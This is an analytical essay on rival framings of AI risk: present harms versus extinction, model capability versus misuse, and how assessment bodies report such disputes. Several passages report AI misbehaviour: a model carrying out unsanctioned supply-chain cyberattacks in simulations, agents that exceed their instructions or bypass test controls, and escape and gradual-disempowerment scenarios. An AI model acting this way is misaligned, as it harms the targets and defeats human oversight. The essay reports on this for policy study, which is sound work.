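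Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on the public in three survey experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, and how much impact they would have.

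Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms should have fallen. They rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

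One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The third and largest experiment instead found an insignificant rise of 0.11. Its participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

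This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people care less about present harms. But people can rate every risk as a serious concern, while money spent on one risk can't be spent on another. The experiments did not measure what foundations fund, what legislators spend their time on or what young researchers choose to study, and five headlines are a weak substitute for years of news coverage. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

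Swoboda and colleagues looked at institutions and found the distraction argument largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks. Present harms stayed on the agenda in these examples, though we can't tell from them whether governments would have done more about those harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. One member of the team also worked for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded and which has called for a pause in AI development.

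Silva and Oduro believe that the safety movement has moved political attention away from present harms, but their data are about research, where ethics kept a fairly steady share of 5 to 7 percent of all papers while safety grew. The number of ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, though it might have grown faster without competition from safety.

To test the claim about money and time, researchers would have to follow the same funders and committees for years. The answer may well differ from one institution to another. If a parliamentary committee can hold only ten hearings a year, a hearing on extinction takes the place of one on something else. But a foundation that raises money from new donors who fear extinction doesn't necessarily take money away from work on discrimination.

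### Future people, and the word "safety"

Some of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed about distraction. Longtermists, who believe that improving the far future is a key moral priority, also count the people whom extinction would prevent from being born. The budget officer in the earlier example put the disaster first if its probability was above one in 9,000. Counting another 100 billion future people would lower that threshold to about one in 120,000. Measurement can't show whether these people should count, but facts still affect how much the question matters. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if the arguments for an AI catastrophe are weak, causes such as poverty and global health become relatively more attractive.

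Disagreement about how much future people matter probably explains less of the dispute than it seems to. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider it an oversimplification to say that all safety researchers are committed longtermists. Tegmark said in the same interview that extinction was not in the very distant future. If he is right, the victims would include people who suffer discrimination today, so someone can care about extinction without giving weight to future people. Someone may also give weight to future people and still think, like one of the budget officer's colleagues, that a government owes more to those it may already be failing.

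Another part of the dispute is about what words mean. Silva and Oduro deliberately took a narrow definition of "safety" from the policies of leading AI developers. Under their rules, most research on social bias in language models counts as ethics, and they acknowledge that this produces some of the separation they found. Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) would extend the word to the effects of AI on jobs. The meaning of "existential" also varies. Swoboda and colleagues use it mainly for extinction, while the philosopher Toby Ord also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation and a dystopia from which nobody can recover.

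Much of this dispute would disappear if both sides stopped using the word "safety", as in Chalmers's test. But whether discrimination counts as a safety issue would still matter in practice, because it can determine whether a company has to act on it. Leading developers publish frameworks that specify which dangers require them to add safeguards. According to Silva and Oduro, these frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most do not require added safeguards for racial discrimination. NVIDIA's framework is an exception, requiring an ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale".

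### What remains as framing

Even if both sides agreed on the probability of extinction, the effects of funding, the weight of future people and the meaning of "safety", they could still ask different questions about the same system. If a filter is meant to stop a chatbot from producing abuse, one researcher might ask whether a determined user can get round it, while another asks whom it silences. Silva and Oduro found several papers showing that measures of this kind harm speakers of African American English. Researchers almost always treat such harm as a matter of ethics. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the racial harm in terms of safety. A filter could be nearly impossible to get round and still silence the wrong people, so the two researchers could accept all of each other's results and still disagree about whether it works.

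Roytburg and Miller describe the difference as one between control and justice. In her doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) traces it to different theories of knowledge. In her account, safety researchers tend to judge a system by what it does in response to an input, while ethics researchers think nobody can understand a system apart from the society that builds and uses it. She presents this as only one way to look at the dispute.

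Silva and Oduro's figures give her some support. About 94 percent of safety papers relied on automated measurements and 1 percent studied people, compared with 69 percent and 11 percent of ethics papers. But most ethics papers also relied on automated measurements, so many ethics researchers don't fit her description very well.

Under the first step of the earlier test, these two researchers have a dispute only if a single decision has to serve them both, such as whether a company should release the filter. Otherwise they can work separately, as many of the people who wrote the disengaged papers presumably do. For many purposes, present harms and existential risk are two problems that need different work. They become rival framings when somebody has to decide what a single law, budget or institution for "AI risk" should achieve.

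### Attempts to join the frames

Kasirzadeh tried to connect the two problems through their causes. In the usual picture, which she calls decisive existential risk, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster. In accumulative existential risk, smaller harms build up and interact, weakening society until some event triggers a collapse it can't recover from. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission is minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

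Her example is set in 2040. Fabricated images and propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack using AI cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, and riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

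Kasirzadeh argues that if this can happen, separating social risks from existential ones is "epistemically unsound". A regulator who watches only for superintelligence will miss the build-up. She proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI, together with a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find, much as regulators watch for risks to the whole financial system.

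She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic shows how quickly a disruption can spread, not that the world would be unable to recover. Her scenario also depends on an attack that would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much of the collapse comes from accumulated harms. She accepts that the hypothesis needs testing, for example with simulations.

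Other writers have since developed similar ideas. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how humanity could lose control through incremental AI development, without a sudden takeover. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both accounts for leaving out important social mechanisms, and considers their forecasts "rather unlikely". *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes the more modest claim that everyday use of AI may do harm that builds up without any single event breaking a rule. This claim is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on civilisation collapsing. The paper uses the history of social media as a guide to what to investigate, not as proof.

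Even if accumulative existential risk is real, it connects the two frames largely on the terms of people who fear extinction. It gives them a reason to care about discrimination, because discrimination might contribute to a collapse. But an algorithm that denies care to Black patients wrongs them no matter how stable society is, and Kasirzadeh herself notes that some social risks have no existential implications. Silva and Oduro have a similar worry about their own work, that readers will take it as a case for absorbing research on race into safety "on safety's existing terms".

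Working together on particular problems avoids this difficulty, because each side can keep its own reasons, as the Dutch oyster growers and engineers did. Roytburg and Miller suggest tests that require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat social groups fairly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend studying how safeguards interfere with one another, since methods that reduce toxic language can also bias a model against marginalised groups. They don't expect this to end every disagreement, and they think some differences over values are worth preserving.

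### Does calling both frames valid excuse too much?

*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to critics of existential risk, quotes a *Washington Post* article that called extinction from AI "a purely hypothetical risk". Such critics may suspect that calling the risk a "frame" protects weak forecasts from scrutiny. If believing in the risk is just another valid way of seeing the problem, believers can answer any request for evidence by saying that the critic sees the problem differently.

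The question and the forecast should be judged separately. It is reasonable to ask what could end humanity, even if a particular forecast, such as a 20 percent chance of extinction by 2100, is badly founded. The existential risk frame would lose its point, however, if AI could never become powerful enough to cause such a disaster. People who claim that work on existential risk takes money from other work need evidence for their forecast too.

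The objection from justice is harder to answer. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* repeats an earlier charge by one of its authors that wealthy parties in the global North are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". On this view, calling documented discrimination one of two valid frames treats a wrong as a point of view and gives it the same standing as speculation about future harm.

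But two frames can both be valid without having equally strong evidence. Researchers have measured how the health-care algorithm treated Black patients, while nobody can measure an extinction in advance. The objection is still right about a practical danger. A government could spend years discussing frames while the algorithm stayed in use, much as tobacco companies gained time by calling the science unsettled. Regulators can avoid this by enforcing existing discrimination laws immediately, since that duty doesn't depend on how anyone ranks the risk of extinction. They can save the discussion of frames for decisions that are still open, such as how to divide a new research budget.

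## Does AI risk lie in what models can do or in how people use them?

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network. One investigator asks why a company released a model that could do this. Another asks why the hospital was still running software with a flaw it could have fixed years ago. Both want to prevent the next attack, but the first would test models before release and the second would inspect hospitals.

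A capability framing places the risk in what a model can do, while a misuse framing places it in what people do with the model and in the setting where they do it, including the defences they face. This split is separate from the one between present harms and existential risk, since somebody who fears an engineered pandemic could favour either framing.

### Thresholds for models

The capability framing is clearest in AI companies' safety frameworks. A company lists dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each, tests new models against the thresholds, and adds safeguards when a model reaches one.

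The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OODA Loop reported that OpenAI placed a model in this category for the first time in September 2026.

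Anthropic has had a similar policy since 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version tied each capability level to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if it was far from the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the stricter safeguards were ready. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Most of the version in force since July 2026 covers a safety roadmap and risk reports, some of which outsiders review, and the notes on the safety levels are in an appendix.

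A company can test a model before anyone has been harmed, and holding back one model is easier than finding everyone who might abuse it. Some policy researchers want governments, too, to respond to what models can do. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. In response, IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat the rapid growth of such abilities as a national security risk.

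The frameworks also look beyond capability. OpenAI estimates how likely severe harm is once a model is in use with its safeguards on. In 2025 it removed persuasion from its framework, saying that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The company now handles persuasion by restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations. This moved persuasion from the capability framing to the use framing, though OpenAI's models were presumably no less persuasive than before.

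In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the change. He accepted that persuasion often needs a society-wide response, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. Measuring a model's persuasiveness better would not resolve his objection, because it is about who is responsible.

### Is safety a property of a model?

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case for the misuse framing in their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, which compares a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They think people in AI assume that safety is a property of the model, and rarely notice the assumption. In their view, it explains why companies spend so much on attacking their own models before release, and why policymakers look for an amount of training computation above which a model becomes dangerous.

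Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on what information a model has. If somebody asks it for a polite email inviting a customer to log in to an account, the text is the same whether the sender is a bank or a thief. The harm comes from the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A developer could make the model refuse all such requests, but that would mostly inconvenience banks. Email filters and browsers can check the sender and the link, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences there.

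They repeated the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and drew a broader policy from it, which they call resilience. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands. Nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint and fails everywhere at once if a thief copies a restricted model. Resilience spreads defences across society, so if one hospital's defences fail, the others still have theirs.

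*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or the place where people use it. This seems right, because the argument from missing context is strong for emails, which are nearly always innocent, but much weaker for requests for detailed help making a deadly virus. Hardly anyone has a good reason to ask a public chatbot for that help, and a model without the knowledge can't provide it to anyone.

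"Misuse" is also a poor description of some harms. In simulations that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran in September 2026, a model carried out cyberattacks that nobody had authorised, with no malicious user involved, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*.

### A third frame

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that analysts had focused on misuse and accidents and missed risks that are neither. They proposed a structural perspective, in which analysts examine how a technology changes the incentives of everyone involved, for instance by making competition more winner-take-all or by creating new trade-offs between safety and performance.

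One of their examples is nuclear deterrence. Suppose AI made it much easier for two hostile countries to locate each other's missiles. In a crisis, each might be tempted to strike before it lost its own. A war could start even if every system worked as its designers intended and neither government wanted one. Testing the models would not reveal the danger, and there would be no criminal to arrest. The remedy would more likely be an agreement between the two countries.

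A structural view also applies to the hospital, which saves money by keeping its old software while patients suffer much of the harm from an attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a related complaint in *Cyber chief* (2026), blaming "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. An investigator who took this view would ask what could make better security worth the hospital's money.

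### One laboratory trial, two readings

Researchers have long worried that AI could help an amateur make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help novices in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use only the internet and half to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

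Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, with success rates of 69 percent with AI and 55 percent without. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of a task, even if they didn't finish it.

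Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, with its stricter safeguards in May 2025. It said it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold, roughly defined as being able to significantly help people with a basic technical education make biological or similar weapons.

Someone with a misuse framing can take the trial as evidence that the thresholds measure the wrong thing. Models that do very well on written biology tests made little difference to laboratory work, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real amateur would have to obtain. On this reading, governments should concentrate on who can buy dangerous materials and equipment.

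Someone with a capability framing can answer that the trial was too small to reassure anyone. Hong and colleagues had expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and the models they tested are now more than a year old. A company deciding whether to release a stronger model would still want to know what that model can do.

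These readings fit the same numbers. Critics of the thresholds emphasise the estimate of 1.4, while a cautious developer has to consider the possibility of 2.6. A larger trial with current models would narrow the range, and both sides should want one, but it would not determine what chance of a pandemic is acceptable.

### From hacking ability to attacks

In cybersecurity, the evidence of capability is stronger, and it is easier to observe capability being turned into harm. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, with results from its hardest test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's designers had followed good security practice and had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 it completed, while an older OpenAI model never succeeded.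 Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's classification of both models as Critical.

The institute had turned off the safeguards that public users face. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Someone who frames AI risk as misuse will think these conditions matter a great deal, because safeguards and defenders help determine the risk. They matter less for a capability threshold, which is meant to show what the model could do if somebody stole it or its safeguards failed.

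Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, shows how hard it can be to separate ability from use. An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then exploit it. On about 15 tests, mostly of exploiting flaws, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, which Epoch AI considered a major advance.

The model's practical advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Anthropic had given selected organisations access to it, with up to $100 million in credits, to secure their software. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But the organisations were also searching much harder, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The new model found one minor flaw in curl, heavily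 checked software that other AI tools had already examined. The jump in discoveries may therefore reflect what people did with AI as much as what this model could do.

In September 2026, software makers were fixing flaws at a record rate, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Two months later, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) explains that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models, and that standard precautions would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

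The NCSC's account supports both framings. AI made attacks faster and cheaper to run, as people who track capabilities had predicted. But the attackers didn't need the most capable models, and they succeeded where organisations had neglected basic security. That is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) said that progress in AI had changed the risk for every organisation. If standard precautions stop working against newer models, the misuse framing will lose some of its appeal.

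### What measurement can settle

An invented example helps separate the factual part of this dispute from the rest. Criminals make 10,000 attempts a year to break into a country's organisations, and 2 percent succeed, so there are 200 break-ins. A new AI model then raises the success rate to 6 percent, or 600 break-ins.

The government considers two plans. Under the first, the developer restricts the model so that only a quarter of the criminals can get it. Those 2,500 criminals break in 150 times (6 percent), and the 7,500 without it also break in 150 times (2 percent), for a total of 300 break-ins. Under the second, everybody can use the model, but organisations fix their oldest weaknesses. This halves the criminals' success rate to 3 percent, which also leaves 300 break-ins.

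Researchers could estimate every number in the example, as well as how long each plan would last. In 2025, open models, which anyone can download and run, lagged 6 to 10 months behind the best models on the AI Security Institute's cyber tests. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a narrower gap by early 2026, but cautioned that this might not hold for the latest jumps in ability. If an open model of equal ability appeared within eight months, the restriction would stop helping, while the repaired software would stay repaired until someone found a new flaw.

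By the five-step test, shared data would end much of this disagreement. Two people who want as few break-ins as possible for the money would choose the same plan once they agreed on the numbers, like the traffic engineer and the police chief discussing the dangerous bend. But the numbers don't show who ought to pay. One person may think that whoever profits from a dangerous tool should answer for what it does. Another may think that criminals are to blame for crimes, and that a hospital has a duty to protect its patients' records whatever tools exist. They could both accept the figure of 300 under either plan and still support different plans.

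This dispute is more empirical than the one over present harms. The two researchers studying the chatbot filter were looking for different failures, but here both sides would count the same break-ins, and each makes predictions that could fail. The case for thresholds would weaken if models kept crossing them for years without an increase in attacks, and the case for resilience would weaken if organisations kept ignoring old flaws after repeated warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor write in AI as Normal Technology that a worldview can seem tautological to the people who hold it, but the claim that a single chokepoint is a brittle defence can be tested.

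### Acting under both frames

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates both uses and models. Its rules on uses ban a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and set strict requirements for AI in sensitive areas, including hiring, education and credit. The same language model may therefore face strict rules in a tool that ranks job applicants and hardly any in one that suggests recipes.

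Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Narayanan and Kapoor had complained that policymakers had no meaningful basis for choosing such a number, and training computation is only a rough proxy for ability. But the European Commission can change the threshold. It can also add models to the group for other reasons, including how many users they have, so even the rules for models take some account of use.

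One good reason to have both sets of rules is that some users are easier to regulate than others. An employer is easy to identify and has a reputation to lose, so a regulator can reasonably hold it responsible for how it uses AI. A criminal gang will not register its software or keep records for an inspector, so rules on use do little to stop it. The regulator can still reach the model's developer and the gang's potential victims.

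The Act also assigns some of the responsibility that measurements do not settle. If a company turns a general-purpose system into a hiring tool, and the system's maker did not intend it for hiring, the company takes on the legal duties of a provider. Most of the duties of the hospital with the old software come from a separate EU directive on network security, which covers hospitals whether or not their attackers use AI.

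## How should a scientific assessment of AI risk report rival framings?

Governments rely on scientific assessments of AI, in which experts review the research and summarise it for officials who can't read it all. The experts have to report disagreements as well as findings, and they can mistake one kind of disagreement for another.

If assessors treat a clash of frames as missing knowledge, they will call for research that can't settle it. Dewulf and Biesbroek point out in *Nine lives of uncertainty in decision-making* that people waste time and money this way, and they remark, in discussing nanotechnology, that new findings may fuel the debate they were meant to end. For example, an assessment might respond to the dispute over present harms and extinction by asking for better forecasts of extinction. Those forecasts would help people who set priorities by expected deaths, but would do little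 for someone who wants documented discrimination stopped first.

The opposite mistake is to treat a dispute about facts as a clash of frames, which excuses people who are wrong. Suppose a company says its AI agents never exceed their instructions, but outside testers have found that they do. An assessment that describes these as two perspectives on agents shields the company from a question its own records could answer. It is also unfair to the testers, whose claim was tested and held up. This mistake can be harder to notice than wasted research, which shows up in a budget, because a false claim reported as a perspective may do no visible harm until somebody acts on it.

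### What a confidence scale can grade

The best-known system for reporting uncertainty comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Under its 2010 guidance note, authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings to judge their confidence in the finding, from very low to very high. If they can also estimate a probability, they report it in words with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for at least 66 percent and "very likely" for at least 90 percent.

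The scale works well for a claim about how far the sea will rise by 2100, but it only grades answers to a question that somebody has already chosen.

An assessment can rate its confidence in each finding correctly and still not show that its readers disagree about what the problem is. Research on AI and jobs is a good example. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and overall employment. Other studies found that employment had fallen since late 2022 among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while older workers in the same occupations held steady or gained. Suppose an assessment correctly rated both findings as high confidence. A reader who thinks the problem is mass unemployment would be reassured, and one who thinks it is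 young people losing their route into a career would be alarmed.

The agreement rating doesn't help report rival framings, because it measures whether experts agree on a finding, and here they agree on both findings. Probabilities don't help either, because rival framings are not competing predictions.

The scale can even make a clash of frames look like ignorance. Suppose half of a chapter's authors count it as a harm when AI keeps someone from getting a first job, and the other half count only dismissals. They might report low agreement about how much AI has harmed workers. An official would probably take that as a sign of poor data and commission another survey.

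Scenarios have the same limitation. Bengio and colleagues use four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which range from stagnation to faster progress by 2030. All four are answers to the question of how capable AI will become, so they would not help someone who thinks an assessment should start from a different question.

### What the International AI Safety Report covers

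World leaders asked for this report at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads more than 100 contributing experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. They make no policy recommendations.

The second edition covers only "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They say this scope is narrower than the first edition's, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Their reasons are that careful analysis is most valuable where scientific understanding is most limited, and that a new UN panel would cover the broader concerns.

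The report therefore includes risks because they are uncertain and tied to the most capable systems, not because they are grave, so its table of contents is not a ranking of dangers. It may leave out discrimination by an ordinary hiring tool partly because researchers already understand that problem fairly well. But it isn't limited to future harms, since it also covers scams and fake sexual images that already hurt people.

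Bengio and colleagues' report sorts risks by cause into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from the widespread use of AI across society. This is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's division into misuse, accidents and structure, so the report doesn't adopt a pure capability framing, even though it chooses its scope by capability. It also discusses ways to make society more resilient. A one-sentence footnote explains that the European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in another sense, which may prevent a dispute about words.

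Another, more consequential footnote limits the section on loss of control to cases in which AI systems actively escape human control. This leaves out cases in which people lose control by gradually handing over too many decisions, and a section on human autonomy covers similar cases only partly. Readers who think gradual loss of control is the main danger will find their problem divided between two categories.

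In their section on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues explain what experts disagree about, which is more useful than only recording that they disagree. They trace the dispute to what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and how people will deploy them. All three are empirical questions. This fits what Koçak and colleagues found in podcast interviews.

But the section also describes some experts as thinking these scenarios "sufficiently likely that they merit attention". This combines a judgement about probability with a judgement about whether that probability merits attention, and people who agree on the first can disagree on the second. The contributors, a varied group that included Kasirzadeh and Kapoor among the writers and Narayanan among the senior advisers, could have reported the second judgement separately.

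Two shorter updates appeared between the two editions. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, explained the first by the speed of progress. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) covered technical safeguards and the safety frameworks that at least 12 AI companies had by then. Such updates probably favour the capability framing a little, because the release of a new model prompts comment in a way that continuing unfair treatment by an old system does not.

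Updates are still necessary, though. The second edition, which draws on evidence from before December 2025, concluded that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. In September 2026, the AI Security Institute reported the unauthorised cyberattacks in simulations described earlier. These don't refute the conclusion, but an official should not rely on it without checking what has happened since.

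### What the UN panel has published

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) to document scientific consensus and disagreements without prescribing policy. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The panel's *Preliminary Report* appeared in July 2026. Members affirm broad agreement with the report but do not have to endorse every point.

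The panel covers much more than the *International AI Safety Report*, although the General Assembly excluded military uses. The panel discusses neglected languages, child safety, energy use and democracy as well as cyberattacks and the control of AI agents. Both of the AI splits examined earlier therefore appear in this one document, which makes it a good place to look for rival framings.

The panel promises a "balanced" analysis, by which it means evaluating data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". This rule is sensible for a forecast, but it assumes that people differ only in how optimistic they are. A researcher who studies discrimination and one who studies runaway agents may be equally pessimistic, so an assessment could balance optimism and pessimism while neglecting either researcher's concerns.

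The panel describes seven things it can't yet conclude as gaps in evidence. Several are simply that. For example, nobody knows whether productivity gains in particular tasks will add up to gains for a whole economy, and better data would help. More evidence would also help with another gap, the effect of AI on "cultural and human flourishing", but people would first have to say what they count as flourishing. A teacher who values independent thought and one who values access to knowledge could read the same study of pupils with chatbots and draw opposite conclusions. A United Nations press release came closer to making this distinction when it described governments as facing conflicting "perspectives" as well as conflicting evidence.

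The panel states that evaluators must test the whole deployed system, including the tools, the environment and the users, and not the model alone. This takes a side without presenting it as a choice. Narayanan and Kapoor would welcome the position, and there are good arguments for it, but a company deciding whether to train a more dangerous model needs test results before there are any users. The panel could have named both purposes, assessing a deployed system and deciding whether to train a model, and recommended a test for each.

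The panel is also a little quick to conclude that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. Its evidence is the contrast between a relative fall of roughly 15 percent in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations and near-zero effects in Danish data. But the American figure covers only young workers, and Bengio and colleagues cite an American study that, like a Danish one, found no effect on overall employment. The two countries may differ less than the contrast suggests, because the studies measured different things.

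Elsewhere the panel reports a dispute without explaining what it is about. After describing several elections, it notes that some experts link them to AI-assisted interference and that others "contest that characterization". The experts may disagree about how much fake recordings and recommendation systems affected voters, or about what counts as "interference". These disagreements call for different inquiries, and a reader can't tell which one the experts are having.

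A preliminary report that 40 people produced quickly was bound to have faults like these, and the panel plans shorter briefs on particular topics. It has continued to comment on AI agents since July (International Business Times UK, *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls*, 2026). The panel also faces pressure to emphasise agreement. A commentary from Fudan University said the report's true value lay in its high degree of consensus, though it acknowledged that the panel's task includes recording differing views.

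### Several worldviews in one assessment

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) does for biodiversity roughly what the IPCC does for climate. In 2022 it published an assessment of how people value nature, which treated rival ways of seeing nature as part of its subject.

The IPBES values assessment describes four ways of relating to nature: living from, with, in and as nature. People who live from a river value it for its water and fish. People who live with it care whether the fish thrive, for the fish's own sake. For people who live in it, the river is part of what makes a place home, and those who live as nature regard the river as part of themselves. One person can relate to the river in all four ways. In the Guadiana basin, the farmer mostly speaks about living from nature and the ecologist about living with it.

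The assessment also reviewed more than 1,000 studies that tried to value nature. About 74 percent focused on nature's usefulness, 20 percent on its worth in itself and 6 percent on what the assessment called relational values, such as a community's attachment to a forest. Such a count is useful in an assessment because it shows which frames researchers have neglected. Someone could do the same for AI, and Silva and Oduro's counts of safety and ethics papers are a start. The assessment also set out four routes to a sustainable future, among them a green economy and degrowth, and explained which values each prioritizes. Governments approved its summary, so states can evidently accept a scientific document that contains more than one worldview.

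One critic of the assessment, Rogelio Luque-Lora, questioned in *The Trouble with Relational Values* (2023) how well the idea of relational values had been worked out. If relational values are hard to separate from the other kinds, the figure of 6 percent is less reliable than it looks. The assessment is also not neutral between worldviews. It attributes the loss of biodiversity partly to a focus on short-term profit and growth, and calls for governments to give other values more weight. That may be right, but a reader who thinks markets protect nature best will not see it as merely describing the options.

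An official who has to approve or refuse a dam also has no rule for choosing between the four ways of living, and it isn't clear that a scientific body should supply one. The same source found that fewer than 5 percent of published valuation studies reported any use in a policy decision, so describing more values doesn't guarantee that anybody will act on them.

### Ways of reporting, and what they cost

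The easiest improvement is for an assessment to state its frame, meaning the question it addresses, what it leaves out and why. The *International AI Safety Report* already does much of this. But people quote findings without the scope note, and someone whose problem falls outside that scope has to hope that another body will take it up.

A more ambitious assessment could include parallel findings. For instance, it could have two versions of a chapter on jobs, one about total employment and one about who loses. This would lengthen an already long document. It can also produce what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalised coexistence, in which groups share a venue without engaging with each other's concerns. They warn that the result may look like unity when nobody has connected the two. Problems that concern both groups can then go unnoticed, and either group can adopt the other's language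 to hide that its own priorities haven't changed.

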